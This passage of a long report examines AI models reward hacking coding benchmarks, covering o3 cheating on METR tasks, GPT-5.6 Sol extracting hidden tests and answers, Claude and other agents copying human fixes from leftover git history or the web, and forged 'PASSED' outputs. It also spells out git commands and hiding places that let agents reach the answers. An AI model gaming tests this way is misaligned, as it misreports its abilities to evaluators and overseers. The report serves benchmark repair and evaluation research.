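This drop is too large to be likely by chance, even with only ten runs per prompt. In the participant's interpretation, o3 knew it was being tested and treated the task as a game, where tricks are fair unless the rules penalize them. But the result also fits a model that knew it was cheating and cared only about its score, since the warning would deter that model too by threatening it with disqualification.

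For a final test, the participant rewrote the task as a casual message from a colleague about to go to lunch. If o3 cheated because it treated the task as a game, a realistic request should have reduced the cheating, but o3 went back to its earlier behaviour. The participant suspected that the message was too obviously made up, and thought the same might be true of METR's Alzheimer's prompt. That may be right, but it makes the game explanation hard to refute, because any prompt that fails to reduce cheating can be called unconvincing.

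The two readings are also compatible, since someone playing a game can know that a move isn't what the organiser intended. Some evidence suggests that models may also talk themselves into regarding an exploit as acceptable. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, published in May 2026, found an explicit rationale in the chain of thought in 72% of reward hacking episodes. According to Rogero, Thaman took this to suggest that models often present exploits to themselves as legitimate problem-solving.

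Asking o3 politely not to hack the scoring didn't work, and it still hacked three in ten runs when threatened with a penalty.

### What METR repaired, and when

METR's first remedy was to give every successful exploit it detected a score of 0, which it had already done in its April 2025 results. Because METR maintained the tasks, ran the evaluation and found the problem, it published the report, the acknowledgement and the corrected scores on the same day, which few outside finders can do.

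This remedy protects the published number only from the exploits that METR catches. The faulty task remains unchanged, so the next model can exploit it too.

On 29 January 2026, more than nine months after the first report, METR released a new version of its suite. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it removed 15 tasks, updated 53 and added 73 from HCAST. Of the updated tasks, 40 received a new definition and 13 only a new estimate of how long a person would need. METR said the tasks it removed or updated were generally confusing, easy to reward-hack or had errors in their scoring function. It did not report how many tasks it changed for each reason, so the number of exploits it closed is unknown.

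The announcement also doesn't name the finetuning task or any other RE-Bench task. The replication used the task suite that METR publishes on GitHub, adapted to newer evaluation software. In December 2025, six months after METR's post, o3 could still cheat on the finetuning task in every run. Anyone who used the public copy then got a task with a known exploit, and without METR's monitoring they would have recorded excellent scores.

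The estimate for o3 rose from 94 to 121 minutes in the new version. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs. Because METR added so many tasks at once, the rise is not evidence of how removing exploits affected the estimate.

### Exploit rates across models

METR's June 2025 post covered recent models in general, although its clearest examples came from o3. By 2026 several groups had compared models systematically. It was natural to expect more capable models to cheat more, because they can find more exploits.

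Rogero lists three comparisons that disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. The software company Cursor found that they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark whose tests can't be passed honestly, showed the same general pattern, but with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception. *SpecBench*, which uses long coding tasks, found less reward hacking from more capable models.

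Thaman's May 2026 comparison helps explain the disagreement. He described reward hacking as "widespread but heterogeneous", meaning that different models hack in different ways. Some models that behaved well on the standard tasks sometimes began to cheat on harder versions of them. A strong model may therefore look honest on an easy benchmark only because it doesn't need an exploit, and look much worse on one it can barely solve. Thaman also associated higher rates of reward hacking with reinforcement learning after the initial training, as one would expect if models learn to hack from rewards.

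How often a model reward hacks can depend heavily on the task. METR considered Claude Opus 4.6's high RE-Bench scores legitimate, but in a report covering February and March 2026, it found that the same model tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts on tasks in an early version of another benchmark, MirrorCode. A model's exploit rate means little without the tasks and prompt used to measure it.

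### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of scoring cheats as failures

Scoring a detected exploit as 0 seemed adequate when o3 cheated in about one run in a hundred. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, showed how this method performs when a model cheats more often (METR, 2026). METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

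Two of the examples concern information that METR had tried to hide. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a hidden test suite. In the other, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In 2025, METR had mainly attributed the low rate on HCAST to agents being unable to see how the benchmark scored them, but a year later GPT-5.6 Sol was actively looking for hidden information.

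METR then had to decide how to count the runs in which the model had cheated. To see why the choice matters, consider the formula behind the time horizon. METR assumes that the odds of success on a task, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are

(h ÷ t)^β,

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1, which is a success rate of 50%.

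Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task eight times. It succeeds honestly three times, cheats three times and fails twice. For simplicity, let β be 1 and use only this task, so that h is 16 hours multiplied by the odds of success. If the cheating runs count as failures, the model has three successes and five failures, and its horizon is 16 × 3/5, or 9.6 hours. The table gives the results for the other ways of counting the cheating runs, next to METR's actual estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

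| Treatment of cheating runs | Successes and failures in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3 and 5 | 9.6 hours | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Discard | 3 and 2 | 24 hours | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | 6 and 2 | 48 hours | More than 270 hours |

A smaller β spreads the results further apart. METR's published horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of roughly 0.6. With that value, the same eight runs would give about 7, 31 and 100 hours. METR's real calculation uses the whole suite, but only a few dozen of its tasks are very long. None would take a person more than 30 hours, so an estimate of 270 hours is far beyond what METR can test.

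METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. This rule is sensible for a leaderboard because it gives developers no credit for exploits. But it likely underestimates capability, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating. Counting the cheats as successes would likely make the estimate too high.

Discarding the runs in which the model cheated would be fair only if it cheated at random. Rogero notes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. If so, the discarded runs include many that would have failed, and the remaining runs make the model look better than it is. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

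METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It also cautioned that the prompts in its agent software and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the high rate may come from METR's own set-up.

METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerously capable, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Readers outside OpenAI have to take some of this on trust, because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions.

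## Future commits left in SWE-bench Verified

o3 had to write special code to fool METR's graders, but on SWE-bench Verified an agent could read the human fix with one ordinary command in git, the program most developers use to record changes to their code. The benchmark's maintainers had tried to hide each project's later history and believed they had succeeded. Evidence that agents were reading that history came out only in September 2025, more than a year after the benchmark's release.

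### How a merged fix becomes a task

According to Epoch AI, SWE-bench tasks come from pull requests that projects had already merged into their code, so every task had a known answer from the start. From each pull request, a script puts changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path into the test patch, and all other changes into the gold patch.

SWE-bench builds its tasks from GitHub issues that have already been fixed, which is an easy way to get thousands of realistic tasks with tests written by people who knew the project. But the fixes are public, and each one is in the repository that the benchmark's maintainers copy to build the task, often only a few commits after the starting point.

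The checks that produced the Verified subset didn't address future commits. OpenAI helped create the subset in August 2024 because its own testing had found tasks that were hard or impossible to solve. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 software developers took part and that three of them reviewed each task to see whether the description was clear and the tests were appropriate. "Verified" therefore means that people considered the task fair to solve, and the label gives little information about what else the container held.

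### Three git commands and what they left behind

Git stores a project as a series of commits. A commit is a snapshot of the files with a message, a date, an identifier called a hash, and the hash of its parent, the commit before it. Git can follow parent hashes from any commit back to the start of the project. A commit doesn't record its successors, so to find later commits, git needs a ref, which is a name that points to a commit. A branch is a ref that moves forward as developers add commits. A tag is a ref that normally stays put, and many projects use one to mark each release.

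Epoch AI published the script that built one of the images for Django, a web framework that supplies 850 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks. Besides setting file permissions and installing software, the script did three things.

1. It cloned the repository from GitHub, which downloads the full history up to the day of the build, tags included.
2. It ran `git reset --hard` with the hash of the starting commit. This returns the files to their old state and moves the local branch back to that commit.
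3. It ran `git remote remove origin`. A remote is git's record of where the copy came from, and removing it deletes the saved address and the refs that track GitHub's branches.

`git log` now shows an agent only the commits up to the starting point. But the third command leaves downloaded tags in place, because git doesn't treat them as part of the remote. If a tag marks a release from two years later, git can still use it to reach every commit in between, including the fix.

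Suppose a project has five commits, A to E. The task starts at B, the human fix is C, and the developers tagged E as version 2.0. The table traces the original script's three commands, then the steps it lacked.

| Step | What still points to E | How an agent can read C |
|---|---|---|
| Clone the repository | Local branch, remote branch, tag | `git log` |
| Reset to B | Remote branch, tag, reflog, ORIG_HEAD | `git log --all` |
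| Remove the remote | Tag, reflog, ORIG_HEAD | `git log --all` |
| Delete the tag | Reflog, ORIG_HEAD | `git reflog`, then `git show` |
| Empty the reflog and delete ORIG_HEAD | Nothing | `git fsck --lost-found`, or `git show` with C's hash |
| Prune unreachable objects | Nothing, and git has erased C, D and E | No longer possible from the local copy |

The reflog is git's local record of where its branches have pointed, and ORIG_HEAD records where a branch pointed before git reset it. Both let developers undo mistakes. For the same reason, git doesn't erase commits when a ref is deleted. Commits that no ref leads to are called unreachable, but their contents stay on disk until git prunes them.

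The order of the steps also matters, because Git won't prune a commit that the reflog still references. A maintainer therefore has to empty the reflog first. By default, Git also keeps unreachable objects from the past two weeks, so the script has to specify immediate pruning. The cleanup is easy to leave incomplete. Adams and colleagues found that SWE-bench Multilingual, a sister benchmark, had lost its extra branches but kept its tags.

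### Epoch's warning and Meta's report

Epoch AI described the weakness in July 2025, in a side note to a post about making SWE-bench's images smaller. It wrote that a model could check out a future tag or recover dangling commits (unreachable commits that are not the parent of any other commit). It judged this "unlikely to be a problem currently" but thought it could become one with future models.

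Epoch nevertheless left the history in its own images because it wanted them to be identical to those the official script would produce, so that people could compare results. As a result, it reproduced the fault in 2,290 packages that anyone could download.

Jacob Kahn, a manager at Meta's AI research lab FAIR, filed issue #465 on SWE-bench's GitHub page in early September. The Star's *Popular AI model performance benchmark may be flawed, Meta researchers warn* (2025), published on 10 September, quotes him as having found "multiple loopholes" and says he posted the issue the previous week. A post on X about the finding went up on 3 September, so he filed the issue on or about that day. The gap between the warning and the evidence was therefore 34 to 64 days, depending on when in July Epoch published.

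The clearest example in Meta's report involved Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already released when Epoch wrote its warning, though Epoch had expected the problem to come from a later, more sophisticated model. Claude added one option to an everyday Git command and didn't need to recover any lost objects.

### What Claude did on pytest-6202

The task pytest-6202 comes from pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. In a 2019 issue, a user reported that pytest dropped a dot from the names of certain tests in its report. The human fix only removed an old text replacement from one function.

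In the trajectory Kahn published, Claude ran `git log` with the option `--all`, which lists the commits reachable from any ref, not just those leading up to the current commit. The visible history ran to September 2024, almost five years after the issue, and included the fix. Claude wrote that later versions of pytest had already fixed the bug and that it needed to apply the same fix to the task's version, 5.2.4, and then copied the change.

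Claude's explanation reads like that of a developer asked to backport a fix to an old release, which is a normal task. Claude did not try to hide what it was doing. But the benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model can fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet, and a developer in 2019 had no later version to consult. Using the later version was cheating under NIST's definition, which does not depend on what the model believed.

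Claude may not have needed the leak in this example. The fix is so small that Claude might well have found it by reading the function, and received the same score. The number of runs in which agents read future commits can therefore overstate the number of undeserved passes.

### The repair and the old scores

Members of the SWE-bench team responded publicly within about a week. One called the fault a classic bug and said the team's code for hiding future history had turned out not to be enough. Another said the team had read many trajectories without catching it because only recent models seemed to use the loophole, perhaps having learned reward hacking in the later stages of training. This agrees with METR's account of where the habit comes from, although newer agents may also run more git commands than older ones.

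Pull request #471 contained the fix, which strips future history from the task images, according to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post for the coding company Cursor. Jain doesn't date the pull request, but GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single series, so only five other entries separate it from Kahn's report. When the report drew wide attention the following week, the maintainers said they had patched the code and were already rolling out new containers. The public report, the acknowledgement and the code fix therefore all fall within roughly eight days.

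According to Jain, further git cleanup followed in pull request #533 in early 2026, at least 120 days after Kahn's report. He doesn't explain what #471 had missed. The new containers also didn't replace every old one, and Cursor was still running images from before the fix when it audited its agents in 2026.

The maintainers don't appear to have rerun the old leaderboard entries. SWE-bench's page for the Verified leaderboard explains why results from different releases of its own agent software may not be comparable, but it doesn't mention the git leak or any rerun because of it. The version numbers on the leaderboard refer to that software, so readers can't use them to determine whether a result came from a repaired image.

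A full rerun would have been difficult because the main leaderboard accepts systems of every kind from outside teams, and the maintainers would have needed each team's software and access to its model. But they could have marked older entries as coming from unsealed images with almost no effort.

### Was it only a tiny fraction of runs?

In the public discussion, a member of the SWE-bench team wrote that only "a tiny fraction" of agents had used the leak, each in very few of its runs, and that the overall picture stayed the same, citing a comment under Kahn's issue. A reader pointed out that the comment described only a quick preliminary search and that, according to the comment, there was no automatic way to check existing trajectories. The reader was willing to believe the claim but didn't think anyone had confirmed it.

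That objection was correct. A quick search can find examples, but it can't show that there are few, especially if it looks for only one or two commands. Better evidence came later.

The best independent check is from CAISI, the NIST centre that searched its old evaluation logs. NIST reports results for five models, each of which attempted 498 tasks once. Claude Opus 4 sometimes viewed future commits, but CAISI found no case in which it viewed the fix for the bug it was working on. If Opus 4 had viewed the fix in 0.6% of its runs, the chance of finding no such case in 498 runs would be about 5%. So the true rate was probably below 0.6%, provided that CAISI didn't miss any cases.

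Some caution is warranted because CAISI used a language model to search the logs and warned that it could have overlooked cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, the model in Kahn's example, also wasn't among the five models. And a commit can help without containing the fix. In the example NIST published, Opus 4 searched the commit log for a string from the tests and found a later commit that changed how the tests for that issue worked.

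On 19 November 2025, 77 days after Kahn's report, the maintainers published the results of a script that compares submitted patches with gold patches (SWE-bench, 2025). The script ignores comments and any files that the gold patch doesn't change, then checks whether every block of changed lines in the gold patch appears word for word in the submission. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7% of a submission's patches matched, or about 34 out of 500. Apart from one outlier, the highest rate was 13%.

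The outlier, a submission called Honeycomb, matched the gold patch in 78.7% of cases. Its makers had uploaded 2,236 predictions instead of 500, and most of the extra ones were probably gold patches included by accident. Only 16 of the 500 that counted matched. The high match rate does at least show that the script can detect wholesale copying.

The script is a weak test for copying on a smaller scale. An honest agent will often match a one-line fix exactly, because there may be only one sensible way to write it, and a model can also reproduce a fix that it remembers from training. But an agent that copies the human solution and renames a variable or adds a line won't match at all. The 13% figure means that no submission apart from the outlier could have gained more than 13 percentage points from verbatim copying, though gains from copying with small changes could have been larger.

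The maintainers said that they would ask for an explanation when more than 20% of a submission's patches matched the gold patches. If an agent would match 34 gold patches without copying, which is the average, and it copied 50 more solutions to problems it couldn't have solved itself, it would match 84 out of 500, or 16.8%. The script wouldn't flag it, even though its score would be 10 percentage points too high.

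A few copied answers matter more when models' scores are close. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 30 tasks. Five copied solutions, or 1% of the benchmark, would equal a sixth of that gain.

Reviewers also disagree somewhat about what to count, so even careful ones could report quite different rates from the same logs. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), which uses a language model to classify agents' shortcuts, treats listing all commits as an exploit. It accepts listing branches or tags only if the agent's reasoning shows no sign of intent to cheat and the agent doesn't combine the command with a forbidden one. Under these rules, Opus 4's look at a future commit could count even though the model never reached the fix. CAISI didn't count it because it was interested in successful cheating.

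*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found more cases like Kahn's, in which models on SWE-bench Verified read human patches in the upstream git history and implemented them verbatim. It also found tasks where models didn't need the history because the issue text already described the gold patch, including which files to change.

The evidence makes the maintainers' claim likely for the average model of mid-2025. It supports the claim much less for any single leaderboard entry, and it doesn't apply to later models, which used the same leak far more often on SWE-bench Pro. The maintainers were also more confident when they first made the claim than the search behind it justified.

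### Should agents see the past?

Several people in the discussion asked why the maintainers didn't delete the git history. Deleting it would have closed the leak completely, and the maintainers wouldn't have had to separate past commits from future ones.

The argument against removing past git history is that developers use it to see when a line changed, who changed it and what problem the change was meant to solve. Epoch AI thought it reasonable for a model to have the same information as a human developer. Some Python projects, including pytest, also work out their version number from git tags during installation, so deleting every tag too early can leave a package that reports the wrong version.

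*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) recommends that the environment contain the source files, tests, dependencies and history up to the starting commit, and nothing later. Superconductor, a company that runs coding agents on its own benchmark tasks, described a cleanup that follows this rule. It keeps the history behind the starting commit, removes all remotes and other refs, deletes git's temporary pointers, empties the reflog and prunes unreachable objects. The agent can still compare versions, make commits and read the earlier history.

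*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) instead uses a harness that deletes the history and starts a new repository with a single commit. One of its test cases shows why. The bug description said the problem was a regression (an old bug that had come back) and gave the number of the earlier issue. The agent searched the log for that number once and opened the commit it found. The paper calls this a perfectly reasonable strategy that any developer would have used, but notes that with regressions, even a commit from before the starting point may contain the answer.

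Whether that is an answer leak depends on what the benchmark is for. SWE-bench imitates ordinary maintenance work, and a developer at the time could also have read the old commit, so finding it seems fair. The case for removing it is stronger in a benchmark meant to test whether a model can work out a security patch on its own.

The single commit is also easier to check, because a maintainer only has to count the commits, while a selective cleanup can miss a pointer. But it makes scores harder to interpret. If a model does worse after the whole history is removed, part of the drop may come from losing legitimate information rather than from closing the leak, and comparing the scores doesn't show how much.

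Epoch AI eventually chose to remove only the history from after the original issue for its own evaluations. It does this each time it starts a container, and it also blocks network access. Because the cleanup happens at the start of the run, it works even on old images like Epoch's, which date from an early version of the SWE-bench code. This avoids the problem Cursor had with its stored copies.

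Epoch's change log doesn't give a separate date for the history cleanup, but it records a major upgrade of the agent software and the environments on 12 February 2026, 162 days after Kahn's report. Epoch then re-evaluated key models, and its main graph now leaves out all results from before the upgrade. Scores rose significantly because Epoch had also improved the agent software and raised the token limits, so the new results don't show how much the leak had raised earlier scores. Later that month, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of faulty tests and contaminated training data, not the git history.

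## The same git leak in SWE-bench Pro, reported in 2025 and found again in 2026

In September 2025, while the SWE-bench team was repairing its images, the data company Scale AI released a harder benchmark with the same leak. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. Scale AI wanted a harder test because the best agents already scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The human solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files, and GPT-5, the best model tested, solved 23.3% of the public tasks.

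To limit training-data contamination, Deng and colleagues chose public projects under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. They reasoned that companies would avoid training on such projects. They also obtained private code from start-ups for 276 tasks and never released it. But these measures don't prevent an answer leak.

### One image per task, with the fix inside

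Each task comes from two consecutive commits, the second of which fixes a bug or adds a feature. The agent starts from the first, so the answer is only one commit ahead.

Software engineers wrote the build instructions for the images by hand and refined them until each project and its tests ran. Scale AI then put an image for every task on Docker Hub, a public image library. Scale AI's instructions for *SWE-Bench Pro* recommend using these images instead of building them from scratch. Sharing images makes results easier to reproduce, but everyone who uses them gets the same faults.

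SWE-bench's original script removed the remote, so an agent could find later code only through a leftover tag or a lost commit. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, a nonprofit distinct from NIST's CAISI), reports that SWE-bench Pro's standard set-up reset the files to the starting commit but removed no history. An agent could therefore find the fix with `git log --all` even if no tag led to it.

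### Issue #7 and the months after it

GitHub user joe-needham reported the leak to Scale AI as issue #7, "Repo state leakage", in the repository for *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). The repository dates from 5 September 2025, about two days after Kahn reported the leak in SWE-bench, and had 19 open issues by 3 October. GitHub numbers issues in order, so the user must have filed #7 between those dates.

The leak stayed open, whatever Scale AI answered. The project's news list up to February 2026 includes new agent software, a fix for some slow tasks and the removal of outdated tests, but no cleanup of the git history. Late that month, when issue #7 was more than four months old, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro until better tests existed. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July because it judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken, a problem separate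 from the leak.

Outsiders who reported problems to Scale AI had mixed experiences. A commenter under *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had reported ambiguous tasks to the repository and got no reply. Adams and colleagues at Poolside contacted Scale AI directly about the git leak in 2026 and called the company "extremely responsive".

### The weekend jump at Poolside

Poolside noticed the leak because Laguna M.1's score rose suddenly during reinforcement learning. The score "leapt 20%" over a weekend to about 64%, which could mean a rise from 44% (146 more of the 731 tasks solved) or from about 53% (about 78 more).

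The team became suspicious because no other benchmark showed the same jump. A real improvement in coding ability should raise scores on similar tests too. Comparing benchmarks takes little work and needs no access to the trajectories, but it fails if the other benchmarks have the same leak, since their scores may then rise together.

The team read the trajectories and found the agent looking up the answers. One task concerned how Ansible, a tool for automating computer management, converts configuration values to the right type. The agent wrote that it would look in the git history for a "reference implementation". It searched the commits on every branch and tag for the term `ensure_type`, listed the files changed in the most relevant commit, and then printed the whole change. Like Claude on the pytest task, it did not try to hide what it was doing.

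Training can encourage this habit. For the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-32B in uncleaned SWE-bench images and counted commands such as `git log --all`. They, too, found that the model tended to earn rewards by looking at future commits.

Poolside removed all history outside the current branch from its copies of the images. It also tried telling the model in the prompt not to copy solutions from "other branches, tags or logs" or from the web. In early tests on a version of the model that was especially prone to cheating, this instruction reduced the copying but didn't end it. After Poolside removed the history, agents also looked for the same fixes online.

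Poolside used only the patched images for its published scores. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the company also had a language model check every run for known forms of cheating, followed by manual review, and found no significant reward hacking.

### Four pull requests and the sibling benchmarks

Poolside published its account on 11 May 2026. By then it had opened pull requests for SWE-bench Pro and for Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark that covers more programming languages, and two more for Harbor, a framework that runs agents on many benchmarks. An adapter converts each benchmark to Harbor's format, and the adapter can still contain the leak after the original benchmark is fixed.

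Adams and colleagues found that the fault took different forms across the SWE-bench family.

| Benchmark | Form of the leak | Poolside's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Commits up to the day the builders copied the project | #94, and #1593 for the Harbor adapter |
| Multi-SWE-bench | Same vulnerability | #101, and #1596 for the Harbor adapter |
| SWE-PolyBench | Published images clean, but images built from the project's code leak | None listed |
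| SWE-bench Multilingual | Other branches removed, but tags may still lead to the fix | None listed |

The post describes all four pull requests as opened, not merged, so 11 May is only the date when a fix was proposed.

Poolside's report on SWE-bench Pro has its own issue, #93, titled "Git reward hacking in SWE-Bench Pro OSS". The account ConnorBAdams, apparently Connor Adams of Poolside, opened it. Press coverage later mentioned #93 alongside findings by the start-up Datacurve, which makes it look like Datacurve's report.

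### How often Claude read the fix

Datacurve, which sells coding data to AI developers, released its own benchmark, DeepSWE, on 25 May 2026. It has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects. To compare it with SWE-bench Pro, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran each task three times with ten model configurations, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. That gave about 90 runs per configuration on SWE-bench Pro.

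According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the judge marked more than 12% of the runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 as cheated. In these runs, Claude found the merged fix in the git history and pasted it into its patch. These cheated runs made up about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's. Gemini models did the same in about 1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

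The 18% and 25% are shares of the models' passes, not gains in score. The models cheated in only about 12% of their runs, and cheating in one run can add at most one pass. If Opus 4.7 cheated in 11 of 90 runs, and those 11 were 18% of its passes, it passed about 61 times, a score of 68%. Without those 11 it would have passed 50 times, or 56%. The leak could therefore have added at most 12 percentage points in this sample, and less if Opus 4.7 could have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

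The sample is small. With 11 cases in 90 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 21%, and the uncertainty is somewhat larger because the runs cover only 30 tasks. The GPT models had no cases in 90 runs, but their true rate could still be up to about 3%. Even so, the difference between Claude and GPT is unlikely to be due to chance. However, a language model made the judgements, and Datacurve has a commercial interest in showing that the leading benchmark is faulty. Datacurve published its tasks and trajectories, so others can check the labels.

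Even the low end of that range is probably more than ten times the rate at which Claude Opus 4 read the fix on SWE-bench Verified, which was probably below 0.6% based on CAISI's search of its logs. Newer models may be more likely to look for the fix, and SWE-bench Pro's harder tasks give them more reason to. Cursor audited trajectories from the later Opus 4.8 Max and found that it extracted the fix from the bundled history in 9% of them.

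A leak that only one family of models uses distorts a ranking more than one that all models use equally. DeepSWE avoids the leak by copying only the starting commit into the container, so models can't see the later commits. GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE and Opus 4.7 scored 54%, but this gap doesn't measure the effect of the leak, because the tasks are different from those in SWE-bench Pro and much larger.

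### Did Datacurve retract its own scores?

The summary of Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself* claims that Datacurve had to retract scores after leaking answers to a model in the same way, but the main text attributes the retracted scores to an unnamed "auditor" who had posted very low results for a rival model. According to an admission the article quotes, the testers had installed the grading tests before the agent started, so the model could read them.

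Such a mistake would also leak answers if the tests gave away the solution, but it has nothing to do with git history. The article doesn't link the admission to a named person or a dated statement, so the claim that Datacurve retracted its own scores remains unconfirmed. Datacurve changed its grading in version 1.1, and the harness now extracts the agent's commits as a patch and tests them in a separate, clean container. This keeps the agent's other changes to its container from affecting the grade, but it isn't evidence that the earlier scores were wrong.

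### CAIS's hardened copy

CAIS had found the git leak by April 2026, before Poolside published its post, while adding SWE-bench Pro to its public dashboard of AI progress. It sent fixes to Harbor and published its own version of the 731 tasks there as `cais/swebenchpro`.

The copy works in three steps.

1. When Docker builds the image, the build file moves the project's git data to a hidden folder and creates a new repository with a single commit called "base".
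2. When the container starts, a script blocks five GitHub addresses by editing the hosts file, the local list that a computer consults to find the address of a website.
3. When the agent has finished, the test script puts the original git data back before grading.

With this change, `git log --all` shows only one commit, but the answer is still in the container. An agent could find the hidden folder by searching the whole disk for git data, and CAIS has published the folder's location. An agent with enough permissions could also reverse the change to the hosts file. CAIS warns that more powerful models may find ways around its fixes. Deleting the later commits, as Poolside did, is safer because the answer is then no longer on the disk.

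### Scale AI's clean release

In October 2026, 12 to 13 months after issue #7, Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI published a revised benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that they removed the git history from every image so that agents could not recover the fix. If Scale AI merged Poolside's repair in the meantime, some users may have had clean images earlier, but only if they also replaced their stored copies.

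V2 closes another gap in the original harness, which ran the tests in the container where the agent had worked. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could get full marks without editing any source code by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". When real agents couldn't download a software component they needed, some forged it outside their patch, and the tests passed. V2 applies the patch to a fresh copy of the image, where those forgeries are missing and the tests fail. A forgery inside the patch would still work, so the team checks patches for that separately.

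### Several benchmarks with almost the same name

A score "on SWE-bench Pro" can now come from quite different tests. The original images are on Docker Hub. Harbor lists both Scale AI's *scale-ai/swe-bench-pro*, with no mention of git history in its description, and the copy by CAIS, which is described as protected against exploits. CAIS warned that the official Harbor images might still be unpatched. Poolside has its own cleaned images. Another team has published SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which blocks code-hosting sites and has 102 rewritten tasks. V2 has only 642 tasks.

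Comparing scores from different versions doesn't show how much the leak mattered. CAIS put some of its results next to the developers' own.

| Model | CAIS, with the simple agent Terminus-2 | CAIS, with OpenAI's Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not given | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not given | 51.6% |

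If the leak were the only difference, Opus 4.6 should score lower in CAIS's protected set-up, and GPT-5.4, which never read the fix in Datacurve's sample, should score about the same. The opposite happened. Anthropic may have used clean images too, and a gap of three points can arise by chance. Agent software matters more here. Changing it moved GPT-5.4 mini's score by 12 points on the same tasks, as much as the leak could have added to Opus 4.7's score in Datacurve's sample. To measure the leak's effect, an evaluator has to run the same model with the same agent software on both the leaky and the clean images.

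V2 makes comparisons over time even harder, because its makers closed the leaks and repaired or removed 480 faulty tasks in the same release. Closing leaks lowers scores, while repairing tasks that rejected correct solutions raises them. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of V2's tasks, but the difference between that score and an older model's score on the original 731 tasks doesn't measure progress.

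## Answers fetched from the web after the repository was cleaned

Removing the later commits from a task image deletes only one copy of the answer. When a task is made from a public fix, an agent with network access can fetch other copies online. GitHub still shows the merged pull request with every changed line. Package archives keep the project's later releases, which contain the fixed code. Some websites carry copies of the benchmark, including its gold patches and hidden tests.

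Maintainers can't take down copies of the answers on the web, and repairing the task images doesn't help, so whoever runs the agent has to restrict its network access. According to *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, SWE-bench and Multi-SWE-bench leave this restriction to the agent software, and none of the benchmarks surveyed in the paper enforced isolation at the network level.

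### Where agents looked next

After Poolside pruned the git history, its agents turned to GitHub. In a SWE-bench Verified run that Adams and colleagues published, the agent tried to clone the Django repository and search its commits since 2020 for `ExpressionWrapper`. It was clearly trying to find the answer, but the command failed.

The team then tried blocking github.com, and agents turned to web archives, the code host Bitbucket and package registries. One agent tried to download release 4.3 of the astronomy library Astropy and print the file it was supposed to fix. It said it wanted to see the function as it was before recent changes, a reasonable thing for a developer to do. The same command with a later version number would have fetched the answer.

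Agents also searched the web for solutions on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks don't come from merged fixes. One task is to list the moves played in a video of the text adventure *Zork*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning site for the route. On another task, an agent found a small rendering program on its author's website. The program had inspired the task but wasn't its solution. Adams and colleagues didn't want to call this cheating, because recognising that a problem resembles a solved one is a large part of engineering.

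Copies of a benchmark are the most direct source of answers. According to Jain, one agent in a study by the coding company Cursor found a SWE-bench mirror that exposed the hidden tests and the gold patch. Another found hidden test files and hardcoded the expected error message. NIST reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks.

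An agent can sometimes infer from its container that an answer exists. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data files. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, which was newer than the fix. When the bug didn't appear, the agent concluded that someone had already solved it and began searching for the solution.

### Agents that reconnected the repository

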